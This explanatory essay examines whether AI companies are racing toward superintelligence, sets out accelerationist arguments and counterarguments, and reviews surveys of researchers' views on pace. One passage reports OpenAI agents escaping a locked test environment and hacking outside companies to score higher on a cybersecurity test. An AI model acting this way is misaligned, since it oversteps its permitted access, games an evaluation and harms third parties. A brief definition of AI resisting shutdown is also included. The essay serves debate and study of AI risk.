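# Are AI developers deliberately racing toward superintelligence, and how common are accelerationist views?

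## What would count as deliberately racing toward superintelligence?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (reported in Curi, Mills and Fried 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

Critics accuse a small group of frontier companies of knowingly hurrying toward a technology that could escape human control. Frontier companies train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts four large ones: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Meta and the startup Thinking Machines also build frontier models,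 according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The companies mostly answer that if one of them slowed down, it would fall behind the others. Some people in technology reject the criticism and think faster development is better.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual or economically valuable work, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, and its leaders openly invoked AGI's arrival when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, Curi and colleagues reported. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A company can truthfully say that it is building AGI without saying whether it also intends to build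 superintelligence.

The idea of superintelligence is older than the AI industry. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

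Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term strictly, for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says that "we are not there yet". A few months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used it more loosely, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and said that this was starting to happen across the industry. Both statements can be true, because by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, while people still chose which problems to work on. The charge of racing to self-improvement could therefore fit a company that has handed most of its programming to AI, or one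 that intends to hand over all of its research.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. It failed in an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack those companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", where scaling means training AI with ever more computing power.

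Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities improve, without stopping development. In Amodei's version, companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes. Pacing, in his comparison, is declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off. Companies also publish safety frameworks, their own rules on which safeguards they must have before they train or release more capable models. Pachocki wants these to become mandatory standards for the whole industry.

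### Four claims inside one word

Racing, as critics use the word of AI companies, means choosing speed in order to be ahead of a rival, at some cost in care. In arguments about superintelligence it runs together four separate claims:

1. The company aims at superintelligence.
2. It hurries in order to beat rivals.
3. It hurries while believing that the result may be catastrophic.
4. It would not slow down even if all its rivals did.

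A company could aim at superintelligence without hurrying, even if it took thirty years. It could also move toward superintelligence in pursuit of another goal. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". On that account, OpenAI is pursuing self-improving systems as a means of staying at the frontier.

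Developers can have reasons to hurry other than competition. Amodei writes that he feels a personal urgency because his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived. A company that hurried only to cure diseases would hurry just as much if it had no competitors. Pachocki's strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against the dangers that other AI poses.

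Executives who believe that superintelligence may be catastrophic can disagree about how likely that is. One may put the chance at one in a thousand and another at one in ten, and most people would judge their decisions very differently. Readers who are told only that a company's leaders "take the risk seriously" learn little about how likely those leaders think a catastrophe is.

Coxon's sentence covers the companies' aim, their hurry and, through the word "gambling", their knowledge of the danger. It leaves open whether they would take a way out of the race. The word "deliberately" doesn't settle that either, because a company races deliberately if its leaders choose the speed knowing what they give up for it, even if they dislike having to make that choice.

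Suppose a company named Larch has one serious rival, Alder. Larch's founders set out to build superintelligence because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer. They cut safety testing from six months to six weeks because Alder is about to release a stronger model. They also believe that developing AI at this speed carries a 10% chance that someone's AI will cause a catastrophe.

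Its leaders then estimate that if both companies slow down, the risk falls to 4% and neither loses ground to the other. If Larch slows alone, they estimate, the risk falls only to 9%, because Alder carries on, and Larch loses customers and influence over how the technology turns out. So Larch keeps going. Later, Alder proposes that both companies return to six months of testing, with inspectors at each company to check, and Larch signs the same day. The claim that Larch would not slow down even if its rivals did was therefore false even before Alder's proposal.

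If Larch instead had founders who thought getting the benefits sooner was worth the extra six points of risk, they would turn the offer down. Until then, an outsider could not have told the two versions of the company apart, because both had cut the same tests and given the same reason.

### Reluctant racers, accelerationists and ordinary competitors

Larch under its first founders is a reluctant racer. It would prefer that everyone slowed down but will not slow down alone. Pachocki comes close to this position in his essay, explaining why OpenAI pursues recursive self-improvement but denying that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective course, especially in the short term. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally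 slow".

An accelerationist wants AI developed faster, or as fast as possible, and opposes measures meant to slow it. Accelerationists may want benefits such as cures to arrive sooner, or they may believe that speed is good in itself. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, made the view an explicit creed. Larch's second founders are accelerationists if they would also oppose rules that slowed everyone. Unlike a reluctant racer, who could slow down if every competitor disappeared, an accelerationist would still see no reason to.

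Opposition to a slowdown is weaker evidence of accelerationism than it looks, because people oppose one for different reasons. Curi and colleagues quote the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in September 2026 that "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not, which is a reason to race. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, also opposed slowing recursive self-improvement, but he wanted to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible" because he worried that one leading lab would gather too much power. People also mean different things by "fast". According to thezvi, opponents of the July statement mostly picture progress that is very fast by historical standards but far slower than the runaway acceleration its signers want to avoid.

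Ordinary commercial competition is different from both. Companies in every industry try to bring out better products sooner, which becomes racing only when they take less care than they otherwise would. It becomes racing toward superintelligence when they are hurrying to improve general capability, rather than price, reliability or a phone app. Commerce can still create pressure to race, even for an executive who never thinks about superintelligence. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slower pace. Competition might also reward care. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo one another on safety.

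### Kinds of evidence and how they mislead

The four claims call for different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company aims at superintelligence | Research plans and budgets that put self-improving or superhuman AI first | Money and staff going mainly to products that need no more general capability |
| It hurries in order to beat rivals | Testing times and release dates that shift when a rival moves | The same speed whether or not a rival is close |
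| It hurries while believing the result may be catastrophic | Risk estimates that leaders give in private as well as in public | Private records in which leaders dismiss the danger |
| It would not slow down even if all rivals did | Refusal of a joint slowdown that every rival would verifiably join | Acceptance of such a slowdown at real cost |

Surveys can show how common a view is, which a collection of quotations cannot. But their results depend on the wording and on who answers, and these problems are worse for petitions. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, so citing the petition as a vote to slow down now misreads it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a count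 that used LinkedIn headcounts to put the signers at about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The other 96% may have disagreed, worried about their careers or never seen the text. Sincere answers can also be mistaken. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as without any AI, but Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

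Public statements are the most direct evidence of aims and beliefs, but speakers have reasons both to understate and to exaggerate their fears. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that executives soften their fears for the press and voice them privately. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have drawn accusations of hype and of "regulatory capture", or steering regulation to suit the companies it should restrain. Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he had no shares to talk up. That supports his sincerity, but a sincere researcher can still misjudge what a company's directors would do. Labels applied by others are even less reliable. Axios called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,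 a leading proponent of AI acceleration in the same article that quoted him saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

Internal records can show where a company's public statements are wrong, but companies choose most of what outsiders see. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had made in one year the benchmark gains that used to take two. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it might help competitors. The published figures are also better evidence of speed than of motive. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August 2026, and that people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. A company could produce those numbers whether it was accelerationist or reluctant.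 Emails and board minutes would reveal more about motive, but outsiders seldom get to read them.

Conduct is harder to fake, because spending money and delaying products have real costs, but it is easy to misinterpret. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke out. Within weeks, Curi and colleagues recount, it had released GPT-6 Astra and revealed an even stronger unreleased model. A critic can call the pause a gesture, while a defender can reply that OpenAI gave up some speed with rivals close behind, and that the stronger model may have been well advanced before the pause began. Judging between them requires knowing what OpenAI paused, for how long, and what it would have done otherwise.

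How a company responds to an offer of joint restraint is the best evidence on whether it would slow down if its rivals did. AI leaders at Davos in January 2026 said that slowing down would probably be better for everyone, as Transformer reported in *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. On one Saturday in September, leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other. But they risk little by agreeing while nobody can enforce the agreement. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also explains that this condition is hard to meet because companies can hide training runs far more easily than states can hide missile silos, and whoever carried on in secret could take the lead.

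Refusals are ambiguous too, since a company may turn down a deal because it expects the other side to cheat. Its response may also depend on who counts as a rival. In the essay that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese projects, so a company that accepted his plan might slow down along with every American competitor and still refuse to slow further. David Sacks, a former Trump official, proposed a different test that same weekend when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. A company that declined would show that it won't slow down without guarantees about its rivals, which companies that race reluctantly already admit.

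## What do accelerationists believe, and what are their arguments?

Accelerationism began as a theory about capitalism, and the philosophers who developed it in the 1990s did not promise that people would benefit. In 1994 Nick Land, then a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, gave a talk called "Meltdown". He opened by describing the Earth's capture by a "technocapital singularity", a runaway fusion of technology and markets, and he predicted that nothing human would survive the near future. Land won a cult following at Warwick for what the magazine profile *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* calls "radical anti-humanism".

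### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

The central idea in Land's *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* is that capitalism is a positive feedback loop. Industry makes things to sell, the sales pay for more industry, and each round makes the next one bigger. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to return a room to a set temperature. Land argues that capitalism's loop has no purpose beyond its own growth, and that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." Land also thinks the time available for decisions keeps shrinking, so public debate about acceleration starts just when it is too late to act.

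Benjamin Noys, a critic of accelerationism, coined the term in a 2010 book, according to *A Marxist heresy?*. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing version that would use capitalism's technology to move beyond capitalism. Land dismissed the project because, by his definition, anything that keeps acceleration going is capital. Younger writers then took up an "unconditional" accelerationism that belonged to neither left nor right. In a November 2025 retrospective in e-flux (2025), Noys asked whether accelerationism had disappeared or mutated.

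Accelerationism took a new form in Silicon Valley. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared in May 2022 in a newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts human extinction from AI among its main worries. Two of the four, "bayeslord" and "Beff Jezos", set out the theory that July. Beff Jezos later turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

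In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that people who build a larger and smarter civilisation through free markets are following the "will of the universe". They base this on thermodynamics, describing life as matter that has arranged itself to capture energy and turn it into entropy, and claiming that the universe favours arrangements that do this better. In their view, intelligence helps living things find energy, and markets help whole civilisations find it.

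Even if the physics were right, it would not show that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* made this point by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body's nutrients return to the soil.

In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord also argue against regulation without appealing to a cosmic purpose. They cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness among its members. They infer that regulators who make companies behave alike reduce variation and so slow adaptation. But natural selection raises the average by eliminating the unfit. A population benefits from that only if it survives its members' failures, which people who fear superintelligence doubt.

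The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published accelerationism's best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and lists Land, Jezos and bayeslord among its "patron saints". He borrows Land's "techno-capital machine" but reverses Land's conclusion, insisting that the machine "works for us". He also says that a campaign of demoralisation against technology has run for six decades under labels including "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

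### Who wants what to go faster

Andreessen is mostly a market-minded techno-optimist. He wants speed because he expects growth to make people richer and healthier, and he cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. James Pethokoukis, who writes on economics and technology, is also a market-minded techno-optimist. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, he sums up Andreessen's manifesto as optimism that technology and growth can improve people's lives. Since this is a claim about human welfare, evidence that very rapid AI development was hurting people would count against it.

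Some accelerationists welcome AI as humanity's successor and could regard the replacement of humans by machines as a success. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", although they attribute outright post-humanism only to parts of the movement, including Jezos himself. They expect intelligence to leave biology behind in order to spread to the stars, and they compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Whether replacement would be a success depends heavily on the new minds being conscious. Jezos and bayeslord say there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences because evolution would favour conscious ones, but they offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, the successor civilisation could have nobody in it to enjoy what it achieved.

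Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in November 2023 with "d/acc", where the "d" stands chiefly for "defensive". Buterin wants to speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He does not favour accelerating AI in general, and in January 2025 he suggested creating the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. An event at San Francisco's Frontier Tower in March 2026 set him against Beff Jezos, according to *Fear & Loathing in the Acceleration Lane* (2026).

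The problem with d/acc is that the same AI model can often be used for both defense and attack. A model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix will also find them for thieves to exploit. Anyone who accepts Pachocki's argument that defenders need smarter models could therefore use d/acc to justify building frontier models quickly.

### Delay costs lives that AI could save

The moral argument for speed runs as follows.

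1. Advanced AI will prevent many deaths.
2. Slowing its development postpones the date when it starts to prevent them.
3. Nothing that a slowdown achieves is worth as many lives.
4. Therefore, slowing AI development is wrong.

Andreessen writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in response about the lives that AI could just as theoretically end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine.

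The dispute depends on what share of deaths advanced AI would prevent and how much hurrying would add to the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose hurrying brings advanced AI one year earlier but slightly raises the chance that AI kills everyone. The gain is 60 million multiplied by the share of deaths that AI would prevent. The expected loss is 8 billion multiplied by the added risk.

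| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives saved by arriving a year earlier | Added extinction risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.375 percentage points |
| 100% | 60 million | 0.75 percentage points |

Even if AI would prevent every death on Earth, developing it a year sooner stops being worthwhile once that adds three-quarters of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. The most important assumption is therefore how much a year of delay would reduce that risk. If it reduces the risk by one percentage point, delay saves 80 million lives in expectation, more than AI could save in this example by arriving a year earlier. If it reduces the risk by only a hundredth of a point, delay saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and hurrying is better even if AI would prevent only one death in fifty.

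To support a year's delay, people who think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone therefore need only believe that a year of extra care would remove a tenth of the danger. Most e/acc supporters think the danger is negligible, so they would expect almost no safety benefit from a delay. In the example of the two invented companies, Larch and Alder, slowing down together cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4%. If that catastrophe meant extinction, the slowdown would save 480 million lives in expectation. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, the companies could wait sixteen years before the delay led to more expected deaths than it prevented.

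Other assumptions move the threshold too:

- **Future people.** If people who would never be born count as losses, extinction becomes far worse. Adding 100 billion of them lowers the threshold in the table's last row from 0.75 points to about 0.06. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.
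- **Years of life.** Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, while the average victim of a catastrophe lost forty, the threshold would fall to a quarter of the figures in the table. A cure for ageing would largely remove this difference, because both groups would then have centuries at stake.
- **Bottlenecks.** Drug trials, factories and hospitals would still take time. If slowing frontier AI by a year delayed cures by only three months, the benefit of hurrying would also shrink to a quarter.
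- **Other dangers.** Accelerationists can reply that advanced AI might prevent pandemics or nuclear war. If those carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction that AI would remove, a year's delay costs another 8 million lives in expectation.

The argument is strongest for someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill everyone, or that slowing down would not make it safer. It is also strong when applied to AI that finds drugs without adding much to general capability, and few supporters of pacing want to slow that kind of AI down.

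### Safety is learned by building and deploying

Many accelerationists think faster development makes AI safer. *AI acceleration*, an essay from Pethokoukis's newsletter, is subtitled "the solution to AI risk". Accelerationists argue that nobody can foresee every way a complicated system will fail, and that engineers can fix only the failures they see. On this view, engineers see more failures when they build and release more systems, so slower development means slower learning. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators work from simple models of a chaotic society and will usually guess wrong.

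Trial and error works when people notice the errors and survive them. OpenAI learned from its agents' breakout that its containment was too weak, but outsiders bore the consequences. Engineers also need time to apply what they learn from one system before a more capable one replaces it.

An accelerationist can reply that this is a reason to have the accidents now, while AI is weak enough for people to recover. That is a good argument for releasing today's models widely and studying what goes wrong, but a much weaker one for hurrying to build stronger models. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* collects arguments against a slowdown, including the suggestion that safety work goes best just before researchers build the dangerous system. But a developer who believed that would want to approach the danger quickly and then stop for a long time, which may be hard for a company with a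 rival close behind.

### A pause makes the later jump larger

One accelerationist argument is that pausing AI training would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power. Chip makers would keep producing more and better chips during the pause, and companies could use all of them at once when it ended. AI would then improve suddenly, giving society less time to adapt than it would have had with steady progress.

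If the computing power available for the largest training run quadruples every year, the first run after a two-year pause could use sixteen times as much as the last run before it. People would have had no intermediate models from which to learn what was coming.

The weak point is the assumption that chips would pile up at the same rate during a pause. Companies buy many of their chips to train new models, so a long pause would reduce orders, and a treaty could limit chip production as well as training. Even if AI leapt forward after a two-year pause, powerful AI would arrive no sooner than it would have without the pause, and the world could use those two years to prepare.

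Accelerationists can answer that companies would keep buying chips to run their existing models and could later switch those chips to training. This overhang is a real objection to a pause that stops training but doesn't restrict chips, and a much weaker one to pacing. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position, but describes pacing as adjusting the speed of development, going faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't keep up. Under pacing, companies would still train intermediate models, so less of the new computing power would go into a single large jump in capabilities.

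### Regulation entrenches incumbents

Andreessen's manifesto lists monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among its enemies, and holds that free markets prevent the first two. Accelerationists argue that large AI companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while small ones can't, and that large companies also have the staff and money to influence how officials write the rules. They conclude that rules meant to slow AI would leave a few companies, or a government allied with them, in control of the most powerful technology in the world.

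This suspicion has some support, because a slowdown could benefit the leading labs. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that their calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that pacing would also help them strategically by giving them time to deal with "overhangs" (not stockpiled chips) created by their models' progress. Investors in smaller companies have interests too. Andreessen's firm has invested in dozens of AI companies, according to Mother Jones, and many startups would benefit from lighter rules.

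Leaving AI unregulated may not spread power either. Training a frontier model already costs more than most companies can raise. If AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could become permanent, and the winner of an unregulated race might hold more power than any incumbent that regulation protects. Legislators can also write rules that apply only above a high threshold of computing power, which would exempt nearly every startup.

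Accelerationists reply that governments tend to lower such thresholds and to keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. thezvi, who supports pacing, concedes part of this. He writes that someone must have the power to steer and that there are reasons to worry about who that is, so he wants people to work on doing it well. The accelerationists' argument is a good reason to prefer narrow rules and outside checks on regulators, but it doesn't show that power would be more widely shared with no rules.

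### Nobody can stop it anyway

Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes an e/acc manifesto's claim that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". Supporters of a more practical version of this argument say that many companies and countries can build advanced AI, and that any of them can replace one that slows down. They think it is hopeless to persuade all of them to slow down together, and that anyone who tries will give up influence and change nothing. Their most common example is competition with China.

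If progress were unstoppable, though, accelerationists would have little to campaign against, and Andreessen doesn't seem to believe that it is. He complains that bad ideas "effectively outlawed" nuclear fission and prevented the United States from building the thousand reactors that President Nixon had called for by 2000. By his account, opponents held back a powerful and profitable technology for decades.

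An accelerationist might answer that only some countries turned away from nuclear power, and that software is much easier to copy than a reactor. That is a fair reason to doubt that anyone could ban AI permanently and worldwide. A delay of two or three years is a far more modest goal, and at the frontier only a handful of companies and governments would have to agree to it.

### The accelerationist case for going slower

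Andreessen Horowitz reposted a conversation between its founders about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023) on 1 January 2026, so the firm apparently still thought the 2023 case worth making. Other people who want AI to succeed had become impatient with the movement. Leicht's 2026 essay *Failing the Future* accuses accelerationists of "regulatory nihilism" in a passage headed "Can't Fight Something With Nothing". Leicht also tells people who worry about safety not to celebrate accelerationists' failures, because he wants the two sides to cooperate.

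In September 2026, the writer Venkatesh Rao argued that accelerationists should switch to supporting the pacing of frontier AI development. A subtitle in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) states his thesis: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". It adapts a military saying, which means that soldiers who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save.

Nuclear power, Andreessen's own example, shows how that could apply to AI. Suppose that developing AI at full speed carries a 30% chance of an accident so bad that governments ban further work for ten years. The expected delay is three years. If pacing delayed AI by one year and removed most of that chance, an accelerationist who wanted powerful AI as soon as possible would choose pacing. With a 5% chance of a ban, the expected delay is only six months, and full speed would be faster. So an accelerationist who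 didn't care about extinction could still accept or reject pacing, depending on how likely a serious accident is and how harshly governments would react.

Rao's support for pacing didn't come from effective altruism, which he has criticized. Four days after the essay first appeared in his newsletter, he published another, "EA Safety", subtitled "EA promises to solve AI Safety. Now we have two problems." In October, *Cognitive Mercantilism* (Rao, 2026) compared panic about AI to the fears of people before capitalism who believed that the world held a fixed amount of wealth and that countries could only take it from one another. Rao shares the accelerationists' optimism about what AI could create, but disagrees that going as fast as possible now is the fastest way to get there.

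## How fast do AI researchers want AI to be developed?

Accelerationism's best-known advocates include a philosopher, a venture capitalist and a physicist, but AI researchers as a group are less keen on speed. More than half of the researchers who answered a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

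"Slowing or stopping" includes both researchers who would slow the pace by a tenth and those who would shut down every frontier training run. The result also concerns only frontier development, so a researcher who builds AI to read X-rays could want the largest models to slow down and medical AI to speed up.

A view held by most survey respondents may not be held by most researchers. If half of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and 55% of those who reply want to slow down, then between 27.5% and 77.5% of everyone invited could want to slow down, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. Surveys of AI researchers usually have response rates far below 50%.

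### What earlier surveys found

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers in October 2023. It invited people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. About 15% of those it reached, or 2,778 people, took part. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, believed it was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

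Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In total, 38.4% chose a faster rate than the current one (15.6% much faster, 22.8% somewhat faster), 34.7% chose a slower rate (29.9% somewhat slower, 4.8% much slower), and 26.9% chose the current rate.

Respondents were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so someone who races only because rivals do could choose "slower" without worrying that those rivals would carry on. Even so, slightly more people chose faster than slower, although fewer than one in six chose "much faster", the answer closest to accelerationism.

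*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a bigger survey, which a team at University College London (UCL) ran between 20 June and 22 July 2024. The team emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from a list of 165,226 who had posted AI papers to an online archive since the start of 2020, and offered no payment. The list included people who build AI, social scientists who study it and scientists in other fields who use it. Recipients started 7,595 questionnaires and finished 5,318, of which the team analysed 4,260, or 4.3% of the number invited. The team's reported response rate of 7.6% counts every questionnaire started.

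The London team asked respondents how far they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that 29% agreed and four in ten disagreed, which leaves about three in ten who took neither side.

Researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey's first full report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its findings. People who believe that AGI will come whatever anyone does may see little point in delay, as some accelerationists do. It could also be that people who are excited about AGI find it easier to believe that it must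 arrive. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were also more afraid of it. About 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of the other respondents, who were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). So believing in AGI seems to go with both more enthusiasm and more fear. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 20.6% were simply positive. People with such mixed feelings could easily give different answers about speed depending on whether a question makes them think of the risks or the benefits.

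The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people in 2025. Asked to choose between priorities, 77% put designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of pursuing AGI directly, and 23% put AGI first. This is better evidence about researchers' aims than about how fast they want AI developed, because someone in the 77% might still want safe medical AI as fast as possible. But it suggests that most of these researchers would not choose the goal OpenAI has set itself.

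Also in 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Overall, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least worried experts knew the fewest such ideas. This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who are already worried seek them out. Even if the sample had been random, the 78% would have a margin of error of almost eight percentage points.

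### The figures do not make a trend

Put side by side, the results seem to show researchers turning against speed.

| Survey | Choice offered | Closer to speed | Closer to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, October 2023, in Grace and colleagues | Best rate of global progress over five years, compared with the current speed | 38.4% faster | 34.7% slower |
| UCL, summer 2024, in O’Donovan and colleagues | Whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible | 29% agreed | About 40% disagreed |
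| AAAI, 2025 | Acceptable risks and benefits, or direct pursuit of AGI | 23% | 77% |
| Survey in Sandle, November 2026 | Whether to slow or stop frontier development | Under half, including anyone undecided | More than half |

A researcher could move from the left of the table to the right without changing her mind. Suppose she wants AI to improve a little faster than it did in 2023, provided that companies test it thoroughly. She would have chosen "somewhat faster" in the AI Impacts survey. A year later, she would have told the London team that she disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, because that leaves no time for thorough testing. She would also have been among the AAAI's 77%. By November 2026, if frontier AI was advancing faster than she ever wanted, she would have voted to slow it down.

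The phrase "current speed" makes answers from different years especially hard to compare. AI was improving faster in 2026 than in 2023, so a researcher who preferred the same pace in both years could have asked for faster development in 2023 and slower development in 2026. Some of the difference between 34.7% and "more than half" may therefore reflect AI companies speeding up progress rather than a change in the pace researchers want.

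In aggregate, respondents in 2023 forecast a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and only a 10% chance by 2027. To someone who expects human-level AI in 25 years, "somewhat faster" progress over the next five years might mean better translation and fewer coding errors, but it would mean something far more drastic to someone who expects AI to automate AI research next year.

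The London survey is also dated. Tech Brew pointed out that its fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers' outlook has changed a good deal since then. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, an academic's essay from November 2026, observes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers feel sure AI won't manage soon.

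Opinions about pace from 2023 or 2024 are a poor guide to what the same researchers would say now, because expectations can shift a lot in a year. AI Impacts measured such a shift by asking the same kind of people the same forecasting question again. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year in the previous six.

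Comparisons within one survey are safer. The London team found that believers in AGI want more speed than disbelievers do, and both groups answered the same questions in the same month. It is also reasonable to rely on one result that holds across very different wordings. None of these surveys found a majority for speed, whether speed meant faster than now, as fast as possible or AGI first.

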